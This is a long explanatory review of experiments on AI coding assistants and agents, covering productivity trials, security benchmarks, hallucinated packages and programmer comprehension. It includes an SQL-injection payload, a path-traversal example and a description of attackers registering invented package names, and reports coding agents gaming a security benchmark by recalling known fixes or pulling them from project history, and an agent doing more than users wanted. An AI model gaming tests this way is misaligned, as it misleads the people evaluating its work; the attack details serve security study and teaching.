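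Familiarity with the work has more support as an explanation for the slowdown, which was larger on issues where developers had rated themselves experienced in that kind of task. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours on his first attempt at Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit. Another said of a specialised part of a codebase he maintained that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me". Two related explanations are the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they depend on. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line keeps old data working, but the model doesn't have access to that knowledge.

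The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, all had to change some of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the attempt and writing the code himself.

The fifth supported explanation is over-optimism. Developers could choose not to use the tools even when AI was allowed, so anyone who judged the tools correctly would have been no slower on those tasks. Over-optimism explains why developers kept using tools that slowed them down, but something else must have caused the slowdown.

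Lack of practice could still explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the slowdown didn't shrink over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that skill takes longer to build. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. He was slower with AI, and including him brings the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero.

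### The follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with the latest tools. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

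Both results are consistent with no effect. But for the returning developers, the change from the first trial is larger than chance would usually produce. A rough calculation from the two published intervals gives *p* of about 0.02, treating the trials as independent and ignoring that the earlier figure includes six other people. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

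Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for the trial. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take him two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

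For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%, but if she keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures 5%. Because of this kind of selection, METR regards its estimates as a probable lower bound on the time AI saves these developers.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, a problem that would remain even if every developer submitted every task. Some participants started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished, sometimes with several agents running at once. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer gives it 10 minutes of attention, the task took 10 minutes or 40, depending on what the trial is meant to measure. With completions, the two figures are nearly the same because the programmer is there the whole time.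 METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, set tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably discourage even more of them from taking part.

### Why the trials disagree

The results are easier to compare as changes in time per task. For the three companies, 26% more pull requests in the same working hours would mean about 21% less time per pull request.

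| Trial | AI tools | Code | Change in time per task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot completions | A new program from starter files | −56% (−89% to −21%) |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Copilot completions | Ordinary company work | About −21% (−32% to −6%) |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Completions and short edits | Ten unfamiliar files at Google | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
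| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Completions, chat and an agent | The developer's own project | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| METR, 2025–26, returning developers | Newer tools, including agents | The developer's own project | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, 2025–26, new recruits | Newer tools, including agents | The developer's own project | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The first three trials tested snippets almost entirely. Copilot gained a chat window at about the time the electronics manufacturer began its rollout, but that company has little weight in the combined figure. In METR's trials, developers chose their own mixture of tools. The trials also differed in their developers and code, so the table can't show whether snippets save more time than agents. A direct comparison needs the same people to use both, as in the small study of Copilot and the OpenHands agent discussed later.

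Developers in METR's 2025 trial had better models than anyone in the three earlier trials, so older models can't explain their slowdown. Task length explains little either, since without AI the web server took 161 minutes, the Google task took 114, and METR's issues averaged about two hours. The amount of existing code that a change had to fit varied far more, from a few starter files to more than a million lines.

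A trial's result also depends on how it measures productivity. METR's developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.16). A trial that counted lines of code might have reported a large productivity gain from the same work, which METR found took longer with AI. Pull requests are a better measure than lines, but Cui and colleagues have to assume that the typical size of a pull request stayed the same.

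Familiarity with the code fits most of the evidence. The freelancers had no existing code to know, and Google's engineers were new to the files they had to edit. A suggestion can save such people a search or some reading, while someone who has maintained a project for five years often knows the answer already and only has to check the suggestion. The larger gains among Microsoft's recent hires are weak evidence for the same explanation. In Google's trial, senior engineers seemed, if anything, to benefit more from AI, but that difference was far from significant, and they were as new to the ten files as the other engineers.

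Standards for finished work probably matter about as much as familiarity with the project. The freelancers in the web-server trial were done when twelve tests passed, and Google's engineers when all of theirs did. METR's developers were done when the change was ready to merge into a project with strict reviewers, which also required documentation, new tests and adherence to the project's style. In early experiments, Becker and colleagues found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often resolve the core of an issue correctly but leave out those other requirements. Such an agent might well have finished by the web-server trial's standard, but a METR developer would still have had to do the rest of the work, in code that someone else had written. METR's 2025 data can't separate the effect of high standards from that of familiarity, because all 16 developers knew their projects well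 and all of the projects had high standards.

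## Security tests of suggested code and of delegated programs

A program can pass all its tests and still have a vulnerability, a fault that lets an attacker read, change or destroy something they shouldn't have access to. Ordinary use rarely triggers the fault, so the program seems to work. The speed trials included little testing for such faults, but other researchers have looked for them in Copilot's suggestions, in code that people wrote with an assistant, and in whole programs and changes that a model or agent produced from a description.

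### Copilot without a programmer

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested the preview version of Copilot with nobody choosing or correcting its suggestions. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where an obvious continuation could be unsafe. They asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each and checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable.

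The largest of their three experiments covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues them, ranked as most dangerous in 2021. Half of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of 54 cases, so always taking the first suggestion would have been no safer than picking one at random.

Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a flaw was likely, so the 40% is not an estimate for everyday code. They also looked for just one weakness in each program and did not check whether the program worked. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another test in which Copilot produced certain weaknesses in only about 2% of its answers to HumanEval's general programming problems. Copilot has improved since these tests, but *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review,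 reports that newer versions still generated insecure code.

### One database query, written two ways

One of the unfinished programs was a web page for unsubscribing from a mailing list. It needed a function to remove an email address from a database. Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL, and the function could send this one in either of two ways:

```
# Unsafe: joins the address to the command
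cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Safe: sends the address separately
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Both lines remove `anna@example.org` correctly, but they behave differently if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the address. In the unsafe version, the quotation mark after the `x` ends the address early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then deletes every subscription whose email is `x` or for which 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This attack is called SQL injection. In the safe version, the database looks for a subscriber with that whole string as the address and finds none.

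To notice the flaw, a reviewer has to know that a database can run data as commands and that the second form prevents this. She also has to know that `email` comes from a stranger, which is clear only from another function further down the file. Python has a third form, which puts the address into the text with a percent sign (`"... email = '%s'" % email`). It looks much more like the safe form than the first does, but it is just as dangerous as the first.

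Pearce and colleagues tried 17 versions of this prompt. With the original, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable to injection. None of 18 suggestions were vulnerable when the file already contained another, safely written database function, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was unsafe. With a comment asking for code "in a secure manner", 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, though the increase of four could easily be chance. Copilot was continuing the pattern already in the file, so a programmer working in an old, insecure project would probably have received the worst suggestions.

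### Two studies of people using an assistant

A programmer can reject or repair an unsafe suggestion, so a test of Copilot alone doesn't measure how secure the finished code will be. Two studies from 2022 compared people with and without an assistant and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours for short security-related tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use a version of Codex in a separate window, from which they could copy answers. The other 14 worked without Codex, and everyone could search the web.

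| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant group did worse on four of the five tasks. In the folder task, for example, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords` passes that check, but the two dots lead back out of the folder.

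Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", which is stronger than their statistics support. Across all tasks, their analysis gives *p* = 0.056 after adjusting for experience and security training, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the adjusted single-task results remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The control group was so small that each person accounted for seven percentage points. On the database task, the text reports that 36% of the assistant group's answers and 7% of the control group's allowed SQL injection (*p* = 0.041). The paper's breakdown of the answers gives 21% for the control group, or three people instead of one, and only 21% is consistent with the other categories. With three people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

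Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. A randomly chosen half had short completions in the editor from a smaller Codex model. C programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes such as writing past the end of a piece of text can let an attacker take over the program. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security bugs.

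They used a non-inferiority test, which drug trials use to show that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. They started by assuming that the assisted group has at least 10% more bugs per line, then tested whether the data were inconsistent with that assumption. For severe bugs in functions that compiled (could be turned into a running program), the data were inconsistent with it (*p* = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold (*p* = 0.06). They conclude that the assistant does not introduce new security risks, but that is too broad for one student assignment and a 10% margin they call subjective.

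The result also depends on whether bugs are counted per line, per function or in total. The assisted group had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per compiled function (2.21 against 2.09), because it wrote longer functions. It also completed more functions that compiled (204 against 139), so its compiled code contained 451 severe bugs in total, against 290 for the control group. An assistant that helps people write more code at the same bug rate will still give attackers more bugs to exploit.

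### Why the two studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in programming language and task. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task either, but participants never copied the assistant's output directly on that task, partly because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a third study, with 25 people, found that Copilot improved security only on the more complex of two C tasks. People writing C make many memory errors even without an assistant. In encryption or database work, people who copy a working answer from an assistant may not go on to read the documentation, where they might have found the safe method.

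Differences between the participants can't explain much of the gap in results, since both studies relied mainly on students. How they received the code may have mattered more. Perry's participants asked for an answer and copied it, while Sandoval's received a line or so at a time within their own function and had two weeks to work on it. The studies also measured security differently. One serious mistake made an answer a failure in Perry's study, but added only one bug to an already high total in Sandoval's.

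### Whether the reader catches the flaw

Reading each snippet gives the programmer a chance to catch flaws, but she has to be looking for them and know enough to recognise them.

Sandoval and colleagues also had Codex write the whole shopping-list program without human involvement, one function at a time, keeping any function that compiled. The five solutions they audited had 2.02 severe bugs per compiled function, close to the 2.21 in the assisted students' code. Five solutions to one assignment is a small sample, but it gives no sign that the students filtered out unsafe suggestions. In the assisted group's finished files, 36% of the bugs came from suggestions and 63% from the students' own typing, roughly in line with how much of the code each had contributed.

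Knowledge of security seemed to help in Perry's study. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs into their code, compared with 7% for those with experience. Of the secure answers written with the assistant, 87% differed substantially from anything it had suggested. But people who used the assistant felt safer about their answers on every task. On the folder task, trust in the assistant averaged 4.0 out of 5 among participants who gave insecure answers and 1.5 among those who gave secure ones.

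Professionals using a newer Copilot had similar trouble. Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 freelance Java developers and told them their code would be judged on security as well as function. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The developers recognised this in only 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

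The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. A secure program must check that the server's certificate, its proof of identity, belongs to the intended server. All 44 developers left this check out. None of the code they had written was wrong, so only a reader who already knew that the check was necessary could have noticed that it was missing. Barke and colleagues' participants compared suggestions with the code they had in mind, but this doesn't help a programmer find the omission if the code she has in mind also lacks the check.

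Only two developers deliberately asked Copilot about security. After the study, the researchers used the 38 surviving chats to ask Copilot to review the code against security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing identity checks. It neither fixed nor mentioned three other omissions in the Gmail task. The separate security review therefore found many flaws that the developers had missed, but far from all of them.

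### Whole backends and changes to real projects

When an agent writes the whole change, the reviewer needs the same knowledge but must apply it to much more code. BaxBench tests how secure such code is before anyone reviews it. Each of its 392 tasks asks a model to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. One set of tests checks that the backend works, and another sends it malicious requests written by security experts. One successful attack proves that the backend is insecure, but a backend that survives them all may still have other flaws. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.8% and GPT-5 67.1%, according to Wizwand's *Functional correctness for backend applications on Baxbench*. Those scores count all working backends, including any that an attacker could break into.

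*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in real open-source projects. Agents have to fit their changes into the existing code, and the requests give no guidance on how to make the feature secure. In the best-known result, SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its changes worked in 57% of the tasks but were both working and secure in only 11.8%. Zhao and colleagues' slides for ICML 2026 give the same gap as the share of working solutions that were insecure, 79.3%. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

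The benchmark includes only features for which a human programmer had originally committed a vulnerable version. This makes the tasks unusually hard to do securely, so 79.3% doesn't estimate the rate for agents' work in general. The results also can't be used to compare agents with human programmers, because the selection guarantees that the humans failed every task. The benchmark does show that, on tasks like these, the fact that an agent's code works is poor evidence that it is secure.

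Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to newer agents. Endor Labs sells software-security tools, so it has an interest in the result. The March scores below come from its earlier post, *Is AI Coding Safe?*

| Agent and model | Date | Working | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original SusVibes) | 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
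| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

The share of working solutions rose much more than the share of secure ones. With GPT-5.5, switching from Codex to Cursor raised the share that worked by 22 percentage points and the share that was secure by less than 2. Small differences mean little because Endor Labs has revised its scoring. For example, it raised the security score of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 17.3% to 21.8%.

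Models may also have recalled some of the secure solutions from training, since the original projects fixed these flaws publicly long ago. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* reports that this was the most common form of cheating it confirmed. Agents had also found fixes in the project's history. Endor Labs' later post, *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot*, ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first for both working and secure code, after the company removed some compromised tasks from the count. Any recall that the audits missed would make the agents look more capable than they are.

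A test of more ordinary work gave much better results. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application, with a login, file uploads and search, and said nothing about security settings. They ran 33 attack tests on each result. Both agents' applications passed 92–96% of the tests when built on FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73–75% when built on Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

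Much of the contrast with SusVibes comes from the scoring and the choice of tasks. If all 33 tests count equally, 94% means about two failures, and under BaxBench's rule a single successful attack would make the whole application insecure. But the researchers say that not every failure is equally serious, and the study covered only two agents and 12 sessions. The framework result may be the most useful for a team, because a safe default protects the code even when both the agent and the reviewer overlook the danger.

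### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are pieces of software that other people have published in a public registry. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on around 40,000 programming questions and collected over a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that this study and a similar one by Krishna and colleagues found that the rate of invented names depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

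In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended did not exist. Some of these models were tiny by current standards, and the one that produced the most names, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented nearly half of its names. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a leading agent would invent packages. Giving the models retrieved information cut the rate of nonexistent packages to 11.5%.

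An invented package name is harmless until someone registers it. *PackMonitor* describes how an attacker could collect the names that popular models invent most often and publish malicious packages under them. A check that the package exists would then pass. For this reason, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended. The training data could not have included such a package, even if it exists now.

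When a snippet imports a package whose name the model invented, the code fails because the package isn't installed, and the programmer usually has to type the install command herself. She can look the package up first and may notice that it is a week old and has almost no users. Many programmers would install it anyway, since the name looks right and the code needs it.

An agent can run the install command itself. If the package name is unregistered, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error. Packages can run their own code during installation, so the attack may be over before the programmer sees the diff, where the new package is one line among many. Rejecting the pull request keeps the package out of the product but doesn't undo what it did on the machine. A team can reduce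 the risk by running the agent on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, or by letting it install only packages from an approved list.

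## GitHub Copilot against the OpenHands agent

Most of the trials and security tests so far compared one tool with no tool, or looked at only one kind of tool. In April and May 2025, Chen and colleagues directly compared an assistant with an agent, in what they call the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. Each participant used both GitHub Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source agent that takes requests through a chat window in the browser. OpenHands can visit websites and doesn't ask for approval at each step. Three of the four researchers list an affiliation with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands.

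### Participants, tasks and models

The researchers recruited 20 students through university mailing lists. All of them used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent. Fifteen reported three or more years of professional programming experience. They worked in their own time, for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. Each received a $35 gift card for their time, whether or not their code was correct.

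The study used three types of task, with two tasks of each type. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one type, and the participant worked on that type with both tools.

The data-analysis tasks extended questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. One required a dataset of at least 50 home sales in a Hawaiian town, the higher of two specific sale prices, and advice on when to sell. The bug fixes came from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. In one, a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy crashed when commands were in lower case. For the third type, the researchers wrote their own tasks, which involved adding features to the charting library Matplotlib, such as a function that turns a chart's dark mode on and off.

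In an earlier evaluation, OpenHands had failed to solve the GAIA and SWE-bench problems on its own. That left the human something to contribute, but it also excluded tasks the agent could do alone, which are the easiest to delegate.

OpenHands ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Copilot's chat, participants could choose among Claude Sonnet 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues regard these models as similarly capable, but some of the difference between the tools could come from the models people chose.

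Participants seldom used Copilot's completions. They usually pasted the task description into the chat, as they did with OpenHands, which was a sensible way to start given a ready-made description, an unfamiliar project and a 40-minute limit. The study therefore mostly compares an agent with a chat assistant whose answers the programmer has to put in place and run. It is a weak test of pure completion, especially of what Barke and colleagues called acceleration, where the programmer already knows what the next line should do.

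### More correct solutions with the agent

Participants completed the task correctly 60% of the time with OpenHands and 25% of the time with Copilot (*p* = 0.02). That is 12 correct solutions against 5 if each person did one task per tool, which fits the published standard errors. The "35% increase" the paper reports is in percentage points, and the success rate with OpenHands was more than double the rate with Copilot.

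The standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 64 points. The *p*-value comes from a model that accounts for which task each person had. Fisher's exact test, a simpler test for small counts that ignores the tasks and the pairing, gives about 0.05 for 12 of 20 against 5 of 20. OpenHands probably helped these participants, but the study doesn't establish whether it helped a little or a great deal.

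Nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot in the time allowed. Both tasks required participants to collect data from the web first, and OpenHands had its own browser. Bug fixes seemed the hardest type of task overall, and the agent saved the least time on them. More experienced programmers seemed to gain more from the agent. With only 20 people spread over three types of task, none of these patterns is reliable.

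Marking is another source of uncertainty, because deciding whether an analysis of the housing market meets its description takes more judgement than checking whether a bug fix works. Chen and colleagues don't report hiding from the grader which tool had produced the code.

### Two ways to count the minutes

For correct solutions, participants spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot (*p* = 0.01). The Copilot figure covers the whole session, including typing, reading, installing software, running code and waiting for answers, but the OpenHands figure leaves out the time the agent spent working. Including that time raises the OpenHands average to 27.9 minutes, slightly more than with Copilot.

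The researchers calculated user time with OpenHands by adding up the gaps around each user message, from the agent's last action before the message to its first action after it. This captures the time a user spends inspecting the agent's work and writing the next request, but taken literally, it leaves out some of the user's work.

Suppose a participant takes 4 minutes to read the task and write her first request. The agent works for 8 minutes, she spends 5 minutes reading the result and asking for a correction, the agent works for another 7, and she checks the final version for 3. She has been busy for 12 minutes of a 27-minute session, but the formula counts only the 5 minutes that fall between two agent actions. It leaves out the final check, which matters most for deciding whether to use the code, and any time she spends watching the agent work. It would also count a coffee break before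 her second message as effort.

The averages also exclude every incomplete or incorrect solution, so the Copilot figure is based on about five sessions. The gap in user time is 12.6 minutes, plus or minus about 13 when calculated from the published standard errors alone. The reported *p* of 0.01 suggests that the researchers' test also adjusted for the task. The gap changed noticeably depending on which tool people used first. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who started with OpenHands saw how to approach the problem, which helped them when they switched to Copilot.

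Leaving out failed sessions probably makes Copilot look better than it was. If every failed session took the full 40 minutes, participants spent about 145 minutes per correct solution with Copilot and about 55 with OpenHands. Nearly all of that difference comes from OpenHands's higher success rate. An agent that takes just as long but fails less often still saves time, provided someone can tell which attempts failed.

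How much time the programmer loses during the agent's 15-minute run depends on what she does meanwhile. These participants had only one task at a time, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there". A developer at work could start another task, as some did in METR's second trial, but she would then have to remember where she was in each one. The study didn't measure the effort this takes.

### Who set up, ran and checked the code

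The screen recordings of the Copilot sessions and the logs of the OpenHands sessions show where the user's work went.

| Step | With Copilot | With OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | User pastes the task into the chat, and the model writes the code | User pastes the task into the chat, and the agent writes the code |
| New files and edits | User creates the files and copies the edits over | Agent |
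| Setting up the environment | User installs the right versions of Python and the packages | Agent |
| Running the code | User | Usually the agent, sometimes at the user's request |
| Debugging | User copies the error into the chat, then applies the suggested fix | Agent tries fixes, and the user reports what still looks wrong |
| Checking | User tests the program by hand | User asks the agent to run the code and explain its changes |

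Both tools wrote most of the first draft, so OpenHands' advantage came largely from tasks other than writing code, such as setting up the environment. One participant using Copilot spent about 8 minutes, a fifth of the session, getting the environment to work before they could test anything. Copilot's chat could explain an error about a missing package, but the user still had to run the commands. Participants rarely mentioned the environment to OpenHands.

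OpenHands could also search the project for the files it needed. With Copilot, some people had to add details to the task description and work out where its answer belonged.

Users who did less of the running and debugging also saw less of what went wrong. One Copilot user said "it's the bad code and errors" that helped them understand the changes. OpenHands users tended to judge the result by its behaviour and then ask the agent about it, which meant relying on the agent to explain the work they were checking. One reported that dark mode would not switch off again, and asked whether the agent had installed the new function. Another asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

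Mozannar and colleagues found that users spent 22.4% of a session checking code completions. Chen and colleagues suspect that checking takes an even larger share of users' time with agents. In their study, user time made up about 45% of the total for correct OpenHands solutions, but this figure can't confirm that because it also includes time spent writing requests.

### Less effort, but most would keep Copilot

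After using both tools, participants rated their agreement with statements comparing the two. Chen and colleagues report, in the first version of their paper, the following shares of participants who agreed and disagreed. The rest were neutral.

| Question | Favoured OpenHands | Favoured Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Less mental load | 75% | 10% |
| Able to accomplish new tasks | 70% | 5% |
| Faster | 50% | 35% |
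| More in the flow of work | 45% | 30% |
| More satisfying | 45% | 40% |
| Better understanding of the output | 25% | 55% |
| Would keep using it over the other | 20% | 60% |

The preferences on mental load and new tasks are clear even in this small group (*p* below 0.002 for both). One participant added a feature to Matplotlib without knowing how its code was organised. The evidence for Copilot's advantage on understanding is weaker (*p* = 0.07) and reflects only what people believed they understood. However, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agent users scored substantially lower on comprehension questions.

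The wording of the survey may have exaggerated some of these results, because people tend to agree with the statements they are given. Participants saw statements that OpenHands reduced their mental load and let them do new tasks, and that they understood Copilot's output better and would continue to use Copilot. In each case, the wording favoured the tool that came out ahead.

Another weakness of mental load ratings is that felt effort can differ from measured effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 people read code with and without AI help while responding to a separate signal, a standard way to measure how much attention a task takes. AI help significantly changed their response times (*p* < 0.001) but not their workload ratings (*p* = 0.18). The study tested reading code, not delegating work to an agent.

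Most participants would go back to Copilot, even though most of them had failed with it. They may not have known which of their solutions were correct, and they already used Copilot every week. Several also found OpenHands slow, and some said it did more than they wanted or didn't stop when it should have. One had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. A programmer responsible for that much code could reasonably prefer a tool that writes less.

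### Copilot's two modes in 2026

OpenHands and Copilot differ in their interfaces, their models and how much they do alone. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) removed some of these differences by comparing two modes of one product: Copilot Ask, which answers questions in the chat, and Copilot Agent, which chooses which files to change and proposes edits and commands. In the experiment, presented at the information-systems conference PACIS, 24 developers had to familiarize themselves with existing code and work on it.

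Average completion time was 61.7% lower with the agent than in Ask mode. Self-rated workload fell by 57.4% on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration. Code correctness did not improve significantly, but with a sample of 24, the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful gain or a loss.

This is nearly the reverse of the OpenHands result, where correctness rose and total time did not fall. Task difficulty may explain much of the contrast. A better tool mainly increases the number of people who finish if most run out of time with the weaker one, and mainly shortens the work if most can finish with either. The tools had also changed in the year between the studies, as they had between METR's two trials. Chen and colleagues' figures cover people's first 40 minutes with an agent running on an early-2025 model. A practised user with a newer model might do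 considerably better, though newer models would improve the chat assistant too.

Appelt and Glauben also observed participants shift from active collaboration to passive supervision in agent mode, and they warn of over-reliance and loss of skill. Their experiment was too short to show skills eroding. A later laboratory study tested how well people supervise an agent.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. Participants had to use an agent whose code was sometimes wrong. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases.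 In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The study had no group using snippets, so it can't show that people miss more with an agent than with an assistant. It does suggest that some of the time an agent saves is time its user should have spent checking. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap is the time spent making the repair. But they also went without typing for a larger share of the successful sessions, which fits with pausing to read and think.

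People who often delegated work to AI caught no more silent defects than those who rarely did, so the students' inexperience with agents may matter less for checking than for speed. Skill in Python, however, did help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

A recent visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (*p* = 0.046). The samples are very small, but the result fits the Codex team's warning that automation bias could become harder to guard against as models improve.

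## Experiments on what programmers understand and learn

A programmer who misses a silent defect may have been careless, or may not have understood the code well enough to see it. Several experiments have measured understanding directly, by questioning people about code they had just produced or by asking them to find faults in it or extend it. The results bear on three claims about programmers who delegate code: that they understand that code less well, that they learn less from the work and so are less prepared for other tasks that need the same knowledge, and that they lose skills they already had. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an expert could hand a routine change to an agent, hardly know what is in it, and be no worse a programmer afterwards.

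### A board game built two ways

For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues recruited computer science students, mostly postgraduates, at two US colleges and analysed data from the 54 who passed attention checks. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column.

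The researchers randomly gave each student one of two tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Aider, an open-source agent, edited the student's files directly, showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other tool was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code. It answered syntax questions with generic examples of five lines or fewer and was instructed to refuse to write or debug the game.

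After submitting the game, students answered questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions. A language model adapted the questions to each program, and the researchers checked samples. Nobody had told the students about the test in advance.

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
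| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84% if the four question types are weighted equally.

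The largest gap is the least worrying because it comes from a test of memory for wording, which a reviewer rarely needs. Agent users did little better than guessing when they had to pick out their own snippet from another that did the same job. Without that test, the averages are about 69% for agent users and 80% for the other group. The gap on questions about the code's purpose matters more, because agent users often couldn't say what the code was for even with it in front of them. The groups scored about the same on predicting the effect of a change, which is closest to what a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the site behaved even if they didn't understand its code.

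Students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better with either tool. They also built more accurate games with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because nearly everyone who used it scored high. A teacher or manager who sees only the working program can therefore tell less about how well its author understands it if the author used an agent rather than a chatbot.

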